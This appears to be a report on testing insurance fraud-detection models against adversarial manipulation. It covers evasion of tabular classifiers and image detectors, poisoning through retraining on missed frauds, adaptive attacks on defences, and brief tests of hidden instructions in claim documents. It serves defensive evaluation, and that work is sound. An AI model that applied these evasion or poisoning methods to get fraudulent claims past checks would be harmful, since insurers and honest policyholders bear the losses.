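To tell which of these cases its own model resembles, an insurer needs to know whether the model relies on the editable fields, as well as how many there are. A fraud classifier that gives most weight to the reported severity and the time of the accident may be as exposed as the loan model, while one that relies on claim history and verified links between claims is probably closer to the payment model.

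FraudBench may understate what an attacker can do with categories such as card type or loan purpose. The software stores each category as a row of ones and zeros, and the attack could change each number by at most 0.1. A 1 could fall only to 0.9 and a 0 could rise only to 0.1, so the repair step would always restore the original category. A real applicant can choose a different category on the form. Sony's attack made an equivalent change to the checking-account category and succeeded with that change alone.

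### Results for the defences

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences. Adversarial training adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data. Clipping pulls extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. The third defence, an ensemble, averages the scores of the neural network, an XGBoost model and a simpler statistical model. The table gives PR-AUC, where higher is better. All the attacks followed the rules and limits except the one on the anonymised card data, which had no rules to enforce because its field names have no meaning.

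| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Anonymised card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

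Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules. On loans, it more than reversed the damage from the attack. But the training used the same kind of attack and size of change as the test, which favours this defence. Lunghi and colleagues warn that training against one kind of change typically doesn't protect against others, and that such defences can lower accuracy when there is no attack.

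Clipping probably failed because the attack worked without extreme values. It changed each numerical field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so a typical loan still looked typical. Similarly, a rule that rejects a £50,000 bumper repair would miss a claim that someone had changed from £520 to £480.

The ensemble did best on the anonymised data and very badly on two of the other datasets. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a model for comparison rather than a defence of the neural network, so these results don't prove that averaging causes the weakness. Still, an insurer shouldn't assume that several models are harder to deceive than one.

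The choice of test can change which model looks best. In a black-box attack on online payments, the neural network was the most robust of the three models and XGBoost the least, but the order reversed when the researchers discarded impossible records. An insurer comparing suppliers could therefore buy the wrong model because of how the testers handled impossible records.

### When undetected fraud becomes training data

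Fraud classifiers need regular retraining because customers and fraudsters change their behaviour. Retraining lets a fraudster poison the model without access to the insurer's computers, because the insurer records missed frauds as genuine claims.

Suppose a garage submits ten claims in a year, six of them fraudulent, and the classifier misses all six. The insurer's records now show ten genuine claims from that garage. After retraining, the model may give the garage's claims lower fraud scores, and the garage may then be able to commit larger frauds undetected the next year.

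*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated this kind of attack with transfers from an Italian bank. The attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for eight weeks and could choose the amount and time of each fraudulent transfer, but not its label. The bank's model retrained every one or two weeks and treated any fraud it had missed as legitimate. After successfully stealing from a customer's account, the attacker tried larger amounts.

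An attacker who knew nothing about the bank's model stole between €41,995 and €349,876 on average, depending on the type of model and how quickly the amounts rose. The bank eventually detected fraud against 54% to 91% of the victims, but often too late to prevent large losses. An attacker who knew everything about the model stole up to €1,029,231, and the bank detected none of the fraud.

It is hard to tell how much of this money was due to poisoning, because the attacker deliberately raised the amounts and a model can miss a larger fraud even if poisoning has not affected it. Each missed transfer also became part of the customer's history, which could make the next large transfer look normal even without retraining. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference in most cases.

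Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning is practical in payment systems, because even many fraudsters working together would struggle to add enough transactions to affect a model trained on huge volumes. In Paladini and colleagues' black-box simulations, the missed frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. These findings may be compatible, because changing how a model treats everybody probably requires a great many transactions, while the simulated attacker only needed the bank to accept transfers from 30 accounts.

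Most drivers claim too rarely to influence an insurer's fraud model, which could make it harder to manipulate than a bank's, although a dishonest garage or an organised group could submit claims regularly. But insurers' fraud labels may be less reliable than banks'. *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) describes a company where investigators formally examined fewer than 1% of claims a year, and fewer than half of those investigations resulted in a known fraud label. The vast majority of claims labelled genuine had therefore never been formally investigated.

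If investigators examine only high-scoring claims, they mostly find the kinds of fraud that the model already detects. The insurer can reduce this problem by labelling uninvestigated claims as unknown rather than genuine, and by investigating a random sample of low-scoring claims. The sample would also give it some idea of how much fraud it misses.

Paladini and colleagues tested another defence. They altered genuine transactions in ways that an attacker might, kept the ones that the model missed, and added these, labelled as fraud, to the training data. This stopped some attacks completely, but it increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and for one model it sometimes increased the amount stolen. With increases of that size in false positives, an insurer that wrongly flags 49 of 980 genuine claims would wrongly flag between 56 and 90.

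## What adequate testing before deployment involves

Suppose a motor insurer receives 10,000 photo claims a month and wants to pay those under £1,500 without human review. The customer uploads photographs, a description and a garage invoice, and the insurer combines its photo, document and record checks in one fraud score. About 200 of the claims are fraudulent, and investigators can handle 300 referrals a month. (This insurer and its figures are hypothetical.)

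Researchers have mostly tested single models on public data, but an insurer needs to know how much its whole system would pay out on false claims and how many honest customers it would delay.

### What attackers know, can change and could gain

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens. Their classification is a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the photo-claims system, it might lead to a table like this:

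| Attacker | Knows | Can change | Could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with one claim | What the upload page shows | Photos, description, invoice | Up to £1,500, once |
| Dishonest garage | Hundreds of past estimates | Photos, invoices, the car itself | About £300 on each of 200 claims a year |
| Organised group | Results from several insurers | Photos, documents, phones, identities | Up to £1,500 on each of many policies |
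| Supplier's employee | The model's internals | Possibly the model or its training data | Payment from one of the others |

The garage could gain £60,000 a year, 40 times as much as the driver, so it can justify far more effort. Testers who play the garage should therefore get more time than those who play the driver, and should also get a file of old estimates to study.

Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an attack, such as ordinary inaccuracy. The insurer has to add tests for these flaws, along with tests that use genuine photos of old damage.

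### Keeping test claims apart from training claims

A model can do well in a test by relying on patterns from its training data that won't help with new claims. Separating the training and test claims by time is the most important precaution. The insurer could train the models on claims up to the end of 2025, choose the threshold using claims from January to March 2026, and test on claims from April to June. It should then wait for the investigations of those claims to finish, since a fraud still under investigation may be recorded as genuine. Zeng and colleagues split their financial data at random, so their results are weak evidence of how well a model trained on this year's fraud would detect next year's.

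All claims from one customer should be on the same side of the split between training and test data, and so should all photos of one car. Otherwise the fraud classifier may recognise a name or number plate. If a test team makes all its fakes with one phone, while the genuine photos come from thousands of customers' phones, a detector could get a high score just by recognising the team's phone.

The insurer should also keep some garages and image-generation tools out of the training data. Most document detectors did worse on unfamiliar methods of tampering, and a fraudster can use a tool released last week. But a test with only unfamiliar garages would be too pessimistic, because most real claims come from garages the insurer knows. It is better to report the results for known and unfamiliar garages separately. If the system catches 80% of frauds that involve known garages and 50% of those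 that involve new ones, a group of fraudsters can face the lower rate by setting up a new garage.

Somebody outside the development team should keep the final test set and use it once. If developers try twenty versions of a model on the same claims and choose the best, its score on those claims will be partly due to luck.

### From single models to the whole route to payment

The insurer can begin with each part of the system, because a failure there is easier to diagnose.

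| Part | Test cases | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Damage-assessment model | Undamaged cars, repeated shots of one dent, damage near panel edges, calculated perturbations | Error in the repair estimate, in pounds |
| Image checks | Small edits with the original background, generated scenes, reused photos, erased dents | Fakes missed and honest photos flagged, for each tool |
| Document checks | Changed totals, generated invoices, careful manual forgeries, hidden instructions | Forgeries accepted, and extracted fields that a hidden instruction changed |
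| Fraud classifier | Known frauds with new values in the fields a claimant controls | Frauds that now pass and would still pay |

Good results for every part of a system do not guarantee a good result overall. Suppose the image check misses 100 of 1,000 fake photos, and handlers miss 30% of fakes in a random selection. If handlers also missed 30% of the 100 that passed the image check, 30 fakes would get past both, a combined miss rate of 3%. But if those 100 are also the most convincing to people, handlers might miss 80 of them, which would raise the combined rate to 8%.

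The full test should therefore use the real upload page, including its compression, and the real pricing rules and thresholds. A wrong threshold can invalidate the test, as it did at first in Sony's experiment.

Adequate testing also covers the people who handle claims. The insurer can mix test claims into handlers' ordinary work, after telling them that it sometimes does this. It could show the fraud score on half of these claims and hide it on the rest, to see whether a low score makes handlers less careful. Minutes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026), which brings together US state regulators, record a talk by Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best. He argued that where the output matters, review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to question it. A handler with 90 seconds per claim may have none of these.

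Test claims need their own dummy policies. The insurer must also keep these claims out of its training data and out of any fraud database it shares with other companies, because an invented fraud recorded there could later count against a real car.

### Better measures than average accuracy

With fraud in only 2% of this insurer's claims, accuracy again reveals little. A more useful measure takes account of how many claims the investigators can handle. If K is that number, then:

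detection rate at capacity K = frauds among the K highest-scoring claims / all frauds

Suppose classifier A ranks 120 of 200 fraudulent claims in its top 300 and 160 in its top 1,000, while classifier B ranks 90 in its top 300 and 180 in its top 1,000. If the insurer can refer only 300 claims for investigation, A's detection rate is 60% and B's is 45%. B would be better only for an insurer that could investigate many more claims.

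Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommended judging detectors of adversarial images in a similar way, by the share of attacks they catch when they wrongly flag 1% of genuine images. That 1% rate suits the hypothetical insurer fairly well, because it would wrongly refer 98 of its 9,800 honest claims and still have room to refer all 200 frauds if the system could find them.

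The share of fakes in the test set also affects how reliable a detector's flags appear. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photos. In a test set that is half fake, 94% of its flags are correct. If all 200 frauds among the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims used fake photos, the detector would flag 160 frauds and 490 honest claims. Only about a quarter of those 650 flags would be correct, and investigators could handle fewer than half of them.

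Frauds also differ in value, so the insurer should calculate how much of the money it would lose:

share of fraud loss missed = overpayment on missed frauds / overpayment on all frauds if none were caught

Test results should include both the detection rate and the share of the loss that the system misses. If nine claimants inflate their invoices by £100 each and a tenth inflates one by £1,400, a system that catches only the nine has a detection rate of 90% but misses 61% of the loss. The loss should be calculated from the overpayment rather than the amount claimed, because an invoice changed from £480 to £1,480 costs the insurer £1,000. The detection rate is still useful because one or two big claims can dominate the loss figure.

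Averages can also hide groups on which the system performs badly. If it catches 95% of the fakes from each of three image tools but 39% of those from a fourth, the average is 81%. Fraudsters who learn which tool works will use it, and the real detection rate could soon be closer to 39%. False positives among honest customers need the same analysis, because an average rate of 2% might hide a rate of 8% among people who have old phones or write in a second language.

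When an insurer tests only a few fakes from each of many groups, the worst group's result will often look bad by chance. Suppose the system misses 10% of fakes in each of 20 groups, and the insurer tests 30 fakes from each. There is a 78% chance that the system will miss 20% or more of the tested fakes in at least one group. The insurer should therefore test the worst group again with new fakes before concluding that the weakness is real.

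### How many tests are enough

Suppose the system catches all of 300 independent fake claims. The true miss rate could still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the miss rate p at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If a model goes through about 300 tests without a miss, the insurer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a miss.

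If the insurer allows a few misses, it has to test more claims for the same 1% bound: 473 with one miss, 628 with two and 773 with three. It has to choose the number in advance, because a team that adds claims until the result looks good enough will eventually pass some systems that should have failed.

The tests also have to be independent, and ten pictures of one fake dent are not ten independent tests. Surveyors use a correction for this. If there are n photos in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a group (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then:

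effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 photos of 30 cars, ten per car, and a ρ of 0.5, the effective number of tests is about 55 and the bound rises to about 5%. If all ten photos of a car always gave the same result, the effective number would be 30 and the bound would be 9.5%.

The bound applies only to claims drawn in the same way as the test claims. It describes how common the system's weak points are among those claims, but a rare weak point can still be easy to find. Suppose the system misses 1% of fakes, all of them edits made with one unusual tool. A test of 300 random fakes has about a 5% chance of containing none of these edits. A gang that discovers the tool can then use it for fifty claims and may succeed with all of them.

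For attacks that people design, the insurer should report how many uploads and hours of work a successful attack took, and what the testers knew at the start. Reporting that the testers had 40 claims rejected before one passed is more informative than reporting a success rate of 2.4%, because an insurer might notice 40 rejected claims from the same group.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that ordinary tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. They examined ten methods of detecting adversarial images from seven recent papers, and all ten failed against attacks designed to evade them.

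One method was to train an image network to put adversarial pictures in an extra category. It caught 98.5% of attacks on pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the extra category. Carlini and Wagner then calculated changes to the pictures that would fool the network with this category included, and every attack succeeded. On average, the changes were only about 10% larger than before.

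Another method ran the network many times with random parts of it switched off. The answers should vary more for an adversarial picture than for a genuine one. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked this method, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial pictures because the function they were trying to minimise was badly scaled. With a better function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have greatly overrated the detector. This detector was still the best of the ten, and on the digits the changes needed to beat it were nearly visible.

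The pictures in these experiments were at most 32 pixels wide, so the percentages are weak evidence about phone photos of cars. The lessons about how to test carry over better. For example, one of the strongest methods on digits was completely ineffective on small colour photos, which is a good reason to test with real claim photos.

Similar failures still occur. In 2026 Demchenko and colleagues weakened all three of the generated-image detectors they tested by altering images to target the principle the detectors rely on. Zeng and colleagues' attack on loan records succeeded far more often once it followed the data's rules. Their attack needs a gradient, which XGBoost's decision trees do not provide, so they don't treat the attack's results on XGBoost as evidence of robustness. An insurer could easily overlook this and pass a model after testing it with an attack that could never have worked.

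The hypothetical insurer could run its own tests in the order Carlini and Wagner used. It would first have someone who knows nothing about the defence try strong existing attacks. If these succeed, the insurer would have no reason to pay for more elaborate tests until the supplier has fixed the system.

Adequate testing would give testers full access to the models, thresholds, image check and payment rules. They would look for a single photo that raises the repair estimate, passes the image check and keeps the fraud score below the threshold. They should also run the attack on a copy of the system without its defences. If it fails there too, the attack is probably too weak to show whether the defences work.

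If the full-knowledge attack succeeds, the insurer would repeat it with testers who know the type of defence but have to build their own surrogate model. This shows more realistically what a garage or organised group could do. If the full-knowledge attack fails, attackers who know less should fail too, provided the first attack was well designed.

### Release criteria and limits on automatic payment

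The insurer should set its release criteria before it has any results, when nobody has a reason to change them. The figures below are examples, and another insurer might reasonably choose different ones.

| Measure | Needed before automatic payment begins |
|---|---|
| Frauds caught with 300 referrals a month | At least 60% |
| Share of fraud loss missed | At most 30% |
| Fakes caught from the worst image tool | At least 45%, in a new sample of 300 |
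| Honest claims referred | At most 2% overall and 4% in any group |
| Hidden instructions in documents | No change to any payment in 300 tests |
| Full-knowledge attack | At most £5,000 in simulated payments after 20 days' work |

A system that fails one criterion may still be usable for some claims. If it performs poorly only on scratches, the insurer could send scratch claims to a handler and pay for broken lamps automatically.

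Payment limits reduce the losses from weaknesses that the tests missed. A cap of £1,500 per claim does little to stop a dishonest garage that submits many claims, so the insurer also needs limits per garage, phone and bank account. If each garage were limited to three automatic payments a week, it could collect at most £4,500 a week without a person reviewing its claims. Fraudsters will probably learn to stay just below these limits, which is one reason to check some paid claims at random.

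Suppose 8,000 claims a month qualify for automatic payment and the insurer inspects the cars from 80 of them, chosen at random. If it finds no fraud in 320 inspections over four months, it can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the payments were fraudulent. But 1% would still be 80 payments a month, and an inspector may miss fraud by not recognising that a dent is old.

### Staged rollout and retesting

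Before the system pays anyone, it can run alongside the handlers for a few months, scoring every claim while they make the decisions. When the system and a handler disagree, an investigator should look at the claim, since handlers are sometimes wrong too. The insurer could then pay 5% of eligible claims automatically, with a cap of £500, and raise both figures in steps.

A small rollout can expose software faults and false alarms, but it is too small to measure fraud detection well. About 20 of 1,000 claims would be fraudulent, and if the system caught 15 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, so the insurer would still need to submit test frauds during the rollout. Few fraudsters will have studied the system by then, so a pilot with few problems is weak evidence of how the system will perform the following year.

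Imsirovic recommended deciding in advance which changes will lead to another review. He also wanted companies to be able to show what they did when monitoring found a problem, because a dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence of control. For the photo-claims system, the triggers should include:

- a new version of any model, or a change to its instructions or threshold
- a change of supplier, or an update by the existing one
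- new compression or resizing on the upload page
- the release of a popular image-generation or editing tool
- a sudden change in the number of referrals, or a cluster of claims just under a payment limit

A supplier may update a model without telling its customers. Imsirovic noted that insurers can struggle to get testing rights and notice of important updates, because these depend on the supplier's contract. The insurer can run the same 500 old claims through the system every week and investigate if the results change. This would reveal an unannounced update, but the insurer would need new claims to tell whether the update made the system better or worse.

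The release of a new image tool calls for a retest even if the insurer has changed nothing. A tester could make 50 fakes with the tool in its first week and run a full test if the system misses unusually many. Existing tools can also become more dangerous. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks with ten times the computing budget and no retraining. He concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, since a company can change the risk by giving the same model more attempts or wider permissions.

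If a retest fails, someone must have the authority to stop automatic payments that day. The insurer should practise returning to the previous version of the model, and know how many claims its handlers could process in the meantime.

### What testing costs and what it cannot guarantee

Making 300 good test fakes with each of five image tools, at ten minutes per fake, would take 250 hours, not including the time to design adaptive attacks. Repairers can supply some test material with less work, because many photograph cars before and after a repair, producing matched pictures of the same panel with and without damage.

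A small insurer may not be able to afford all this testing. It could share the cost with the supplier's other customers, who need many of the same tests, although each would still have to test its own thresholds and payment rules. It could also keep its cap on automatic payments low. An insurer that automatically pays only claims under £200 risks less money and can justify a smaller test.

Even an expensive test depends on what the insurer already knows about fraud. Suppose investigators have identified 140 of the 200 frauds in the test claims, and the system catches 120 of those. The measured detection rate is 86%. If the system misses all 60 unidentified frauds, which is plausible because investigators and models may miss the same kinds of fraud, the true rate is 60%. Testers can avoid this problem by creating the frauds, but they can include only the tricks they think of.

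### What regulators require and what they advise

None of the main regulatory documents sets a pass mark for a photo-claims system. Vassilev and colleagues' classification of attacks for NIST, which is voluntary, describes defences against each kind of attack and their limitations. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

US insurance laws on unfair claims settlement apply whether a person or a model makes the decision. NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which state regulators can adopt, sets out what those regulators expect of an insurer's "AIS Program", its controls and processes for using AI responsibly. NAIC has also drafted a set of questionnaires, the *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, to help regulators examine these programs. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, and NAIC aimed to adopt it at its autumn meeting. *NAIC Advances Capital,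 Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) gives the meeting dates as November 14–17.

With the August draft's questionnaires, regulators can ask how an insurer validated each high-risk model before deployment, how it monitors the model's performance, when it last tested the model, and whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary lists a new question about how insurers oversee models from other companies. The draft describes the questionnaires as optional for regulators and not intended to create new requirements for AIS Programs. But an insurer that receives one may have to answer, as Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned about the pilot. The examples in the testing question include drift, accuracy and unfair discrimination but not deliberate deception,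 so an insurer could give a respectable answer without ever having tested a model on an altered photo.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* in August 2025. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and clarifies existing insurance law (EIOPA, 2025), which is the source of the binding duties. DLA Piper (2025) lists the EU's rules on insurers' solvency, on selling insurance and on digital resilience, and says insurers must consider accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk.

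The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) notes that insurers remain responsible for AI they buy from outside developers. It adds that EIOPA suggests checking suppliers carefully and including suitable clauses in contracts.

It is less clear how far EIOPA's approach covers false photos. According to Mondaq's *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management*, the consultation draft calls for systems that resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use. This wording fits a hacker better than a customer who submits a false photo, because the customer is authorised to use the upload page. During the consultation, AAE (2025) suggested that EIOPA address generative AI in claims fraud detection and asked for guidance on whether some non-life claims systems need stronger governance.

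The EU's AI Act places stricter requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. According to Funds Europe, this category includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but no other insurance uses. Estimating the cost of repairing a bumper and screening motor claims for fraud are different tasks, so the hypothetical insurer's system appears to fall outside the high-risk category. It is still subject to the insurance rules that EIOPA's opinion interprets.

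## How model failures become financial losses

Tests before deployment give an insurer two rates: the share of frauds its system catches and the share of honest claims it wrongly flags. To turn these into money, the insurer can add up four costs:

annual cost = (missed frauds × average wrongful payment) + (false positives × cost of a review) + disputes + repairs to the system

The wrongful payment includes only the part of the payout that the insurer did not owe. Dispute costs include complaints, legal fees and compensation. The costs of repairing the model or process include fixing the weakness and handling claims by hand in the meantime.

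### An illustration with 100,000 claims

In this invented example, a motor insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent, and wrongly pays £1,500 on each fraud it misses. If its system catches 80% of the frauds, the insurer misses 400 and loses £600,000. If the system catches only 40%, the loss rises to £1.8 million. If the number of fraudulent claims then doubles to 4,000 and the system still catches 40%, the loss is £3.6 million.

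The system also wrongly flags 3% of the 98,000 honest claims. That makes 2,940 reviews at £150 each, or £441,000.

| | 80% detection | 40% detection | 40% detection, fraud doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Wrongful payments | £600,000 | £1,800,000 | £3,600,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 2,940 | 2,940 | 2,940 |
| Cost of reviewing them | £441,000 | £441,000 | £441,000 |
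| Total before disputes and repairs | £1,041,000 | £2,241,000 | £4,041,000 |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 35% | 21% | 35% |

Even at 80% detection, only about 35% of the flagged claims are fraudulent, because honest claims outnumber frauds by 49 to 1.

Investigators could easily mistake the worst year for the best one, because in both the system refers 4,540 claims, of which 1,600 are fraudulent. In the worst year, the insurer pays an extra £3 million on claims that nobody checked, so it would need to inspect a random sample of paid claims to notice the loss.

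The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing the frauds that the system catches. At 80% detection, this review costs £240,000, which is worthwhile because it prevents £2.4 million in wrongful payments.

The same figures help set the threshold. A £150 review can prevent a £1,500 payment, so it pays for itself if the claim has more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Suppose a lower threshold would raise detection from 80% to 85% but also raise false positives from 3% to 5%. The system would catch 100 more frauds, saving £150,000, but would flag 1,960 more honest claims, costing £294,000. Fewer than 5% of the additional referrals would be fraudulent, so the change would lose money. This assumes that a review always exposes fraud. If reviewers recognised only half the frauds they reviewed, a claim would need a 20% chance of being fraudulent to justify the cost.

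The costs of disputes and of fixing the model are harder to predict. If 30 of the wrongly flagged customers took their complaints further, at £2,000 each, that would add £60,000. If the insurer had to stop automatic payments for a month while it fixed a weakness, and handlers processed 5,000 extra claims at £40 each, that would add £200,000, plus the cost of the fix itself.

### Why a repeatable weakness costs more than a random error

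Suppose a fraudster keeps filing £1,500 claims until the insurer catches one. If each claim passes with probability s, independently of the others, then:

expected number of claims paid before the first is caught = s / (1 − s)

If the system misses 20% of frauds at random, a fraudster who keeps submitting £1,500 claims until caught will have 0.25 claims paid on average, or £375. If the fraudster has found a way of editing photos that passes 98% of the time, the average rises to 49 claims, or £73,500. Payment limits and checks for repeated bank details should reduce the larger figure, but the gap between the two would still be large.

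Other fraudsters may also learn the method, which could lower the detection rate even if the model doesn't change. If the system catches 85% of ordinary frauds but only 5% of those made with a certain editing tool, its overall detection rate falls from 80% to 40% when the tool's share of frauds grows from about 6% to about 56%. Retraining on records that include the missed frauds could lower detection further.

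If a damage-assessment model is equally likely to estimate £200 too much or £200 too little, its errors roughly cancel out over thousands of claims. But a claimant who can take four photos and submit the one with the highest estimate has a 15 in 16 chance of getting at least one estimate that is too high, if the errors are independent. The average overpayment is £175. With 1,000 such claimants a year, the insurer loses £175,000, though it may never classify any of them as fraudsters.

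A weakness in a supplier's model may also expose every insurer that uses it. It could cause losses at ten insurers in the same month, whereas random errors are unlikely to get worse at all ten at once.

### Reserves, premiums, reinsurance and suppliers

The insurer pays the false claims first, but part of the cost can reach other companies and its customers.

A reserve is money an insurer sets aside to pay outstanding claims and the cost of handling them. Insurers estimate it partly from past claims, so Debevoise warns that a rise in undetected image fraud could make reserves less accurate. Suppose an insurer loses £0.6 million, £0.6 million and £1.8 million to fraud in three successive years, and reserves the average, £1 million, for the fourth. If fraud costs £3.6 million that year, the reserve is £2.6 million short. The insurer might blame repair prices or bad weather, since it recorded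 the extra payments as genuine claims. The shortfall would soon become apparent with car repairs, which usually settle quickly, but injury claims can take years to settle, so the insurer could underestimate its costs for much longer.

Whether the insurer can recover the money through premiums depends partly on its competitors. If the 100,000 claims come from a million policies, the extra £3 million is £3 per policy. A competitor without the weakness does not need to charge that £3, so the insurer may have to accept a lower profit or lose customers. If most insurers have the same weakness, they can all pass the loss on to honest drivers through higher prices.

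Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves. In *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud*, Araullo (2026) reports a warning from the reinsurer Gen Re that insurers are under pressure to adapt or absorb mounting losses. How much an insurer absorbs depends on its reinsurance contract. Suppose an insurer pays 2,400 false claims of £1,500 each, a total of £3.6 million. Under a quota share contract, the reinsurer pays a fixed share of every claim. With a share of 30%, it would pay £1.08 million and would probably charge more at the next renewal. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays only the part of a claim or event above a certain amount, such as £1 million. The insurer would then bear the full £3.6 million, unless the contract allowed it to combine the claims as one event.

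The model's supplier may owe the insurer very little. Suppose the insurer pays £200,000 a year for the software and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. The supplier would then cover at most a fifteenth of the extra £3 million, and only if the insurer could prove a breach. If the supplier promised working software but no minimum detection rate, the insurer might have no claim at all. Insurers can try to negotiate a detection standard, but a supplier could reasonably object that detection also depends on the insurer's threshold and on what fraudsters do.

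### Paying part of a claim

An insurer that catches an exaggerated claim still has to decide how much to pay. In the earlier example of the garage invoice changed to £1,480, the customer owed £480. Many American property policies would let the insurer refuse the whole claim if the customer had intentionally misrepresented a material fact. But according to Debevoise, insurers often pay the undisputed amount and refuse the rest when the proof of fraud is not definitive.

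Refusing the whole claim saves the insurer another £480 but is riskier. If losing a dispute would cost £10,000, the refusal stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing exceeds 4.8%. This calculation ignores deterrence, which is the main argument for refusing the whole claim. If claimants know they will still be paid what they are owed when a lie is caught, they have little reason not to lie. Aviva (2026) describes rejecting entire home insurance claims after finding exaggeration.

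In the United States, a customer can sue an insurer for bad faith if it unreasonably denies or delays a valid claim, and these cases can cost far more than the original claim. Feinman (2024), in *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud*, describes a woman injured in a car accident whose insurer, Farmers, failed to investigate her claim fully for nearly two years. A court upheld a jury award of $3.5 million against Farmers, including punitive damages. The case did not involve AI, but an insurer that let a fraud classifier delay claims and never investigated the flags would risk the same accusation. One award of that size would cost more than a year of missed fraud at 80% detection in the illustration.

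Fear of such cases also affects what insurers measure. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Insurance Fraud* (2024) explains that many insurers avoid measuring fraud prevention by refused claims, because a claimant's lawyer could present the statistics as evidence of a pattern of abuse. Many count successful prosecutions instead, which can lead investigators to pursue only the cases that interest prosecutors. An insurer with few prosecutions and no figures on refusals would find it hard to estimate its detection rate.

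### Honest customers under suspicion

A £150 review can cost an honest customer much more than £150. If a quarter of the 2,940 wrongly flagged customers in the illustration could not drive their cars, and each hired a car at £30 a day for ten extra days, they would spend about £220,000 in total. This would appear in the insurer's accounts only if the insurer reimbursed them. The American Academy of Actuaries says delays may fall disproportionately on marginalised communities, and recommends weighing the cost of delay against any savings from fraud prevention.

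In the UK, section 13A of the Insurance Act 2015 requires insurers to pay valid claims within a reasonable time and lets customers seek damages for late payment. A reasonable time includes time to investigate, so a prompt check of a flagged photo should not breach the section. A delay of weeks because investigators have too many referrals is harder to defend.

An accusation of fraud can do more damage than a delay. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3332271* concerns a British couple whom the insurer UKI accused of fraud on the basis of photo metadata. The couple said a lender had declined their mortgage because of the fraud marker on their record. In a provisional decision in 2022, the ombudsman wrote that the metadata issue alone was not enough to show that fraud was more likely than not, and proposed that UKI remove the marker and pay £300. A cost model that counted only the £300 would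 leave out most of the harm to the couple.

In another Financial Ombudsman Service decision, *DRN 5957962*, the ombudsman wrote that insurers need "clear strong proof" of fraud and that a list of concerns and discrepancies is rarely enough. A high fraud score alone would presumably also fall short. But photos can be sufficient evidence. In *DRN 5839775*, a loss adjuster working for Lloyds found that a customer's photos of damaged items were older than the incident she had described. The ombudsman agreed and found that Lloyds had not treated her unfairly.

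The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) has also rejected weak accusations. *‘No compelling evidence’* describes a man whose car disappeared from a railway station. Police found it burnt out and arrested a thief with a long record, but the man's insurer refused the claim, noting among other things that he was behind on his loan repayments. AFCA found for the customer and criticised the investigation. In *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding*, AFCA found the insurer QBE's allegation unproven but let it pause the claim until the customer provided more information. Neither dispute involved a model, but the second suggests that an insurer can respond fairly to a flagged photo by asking for more evidence without accusing the customer of fraud.

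As people learn how realistic generated images have become, insurers may also stop believing genuine evidence. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off* that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that genuine footage is being dismissed as AI-made. This is one investigator's concern, not a measured rate, but it is consistent with the experiment in which people judged 28% of untouched photos to be edited. Customers can't easily prove that a video is real, so insurers should accept other evidence, such as the original file or an inspection of the car.

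### What Aviva's £233 million measures

Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 per claim. That total is mostly money Aviva avoided paying, rather than money it lost. Aviva might have paid less than the full amount even if it had not suspected fraud, because a handler could have negotiated an inflated claim down. An exaggerated claim may also include a genuine loss.

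The total also includes much more than AI-related fraud. Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no number or share. It also describes frauds that a better image detector would not have caught, including exaggerated injuries, inflated repair costs and a staged collision that led to claims worth £470,000. Video evidence showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene of that collision.

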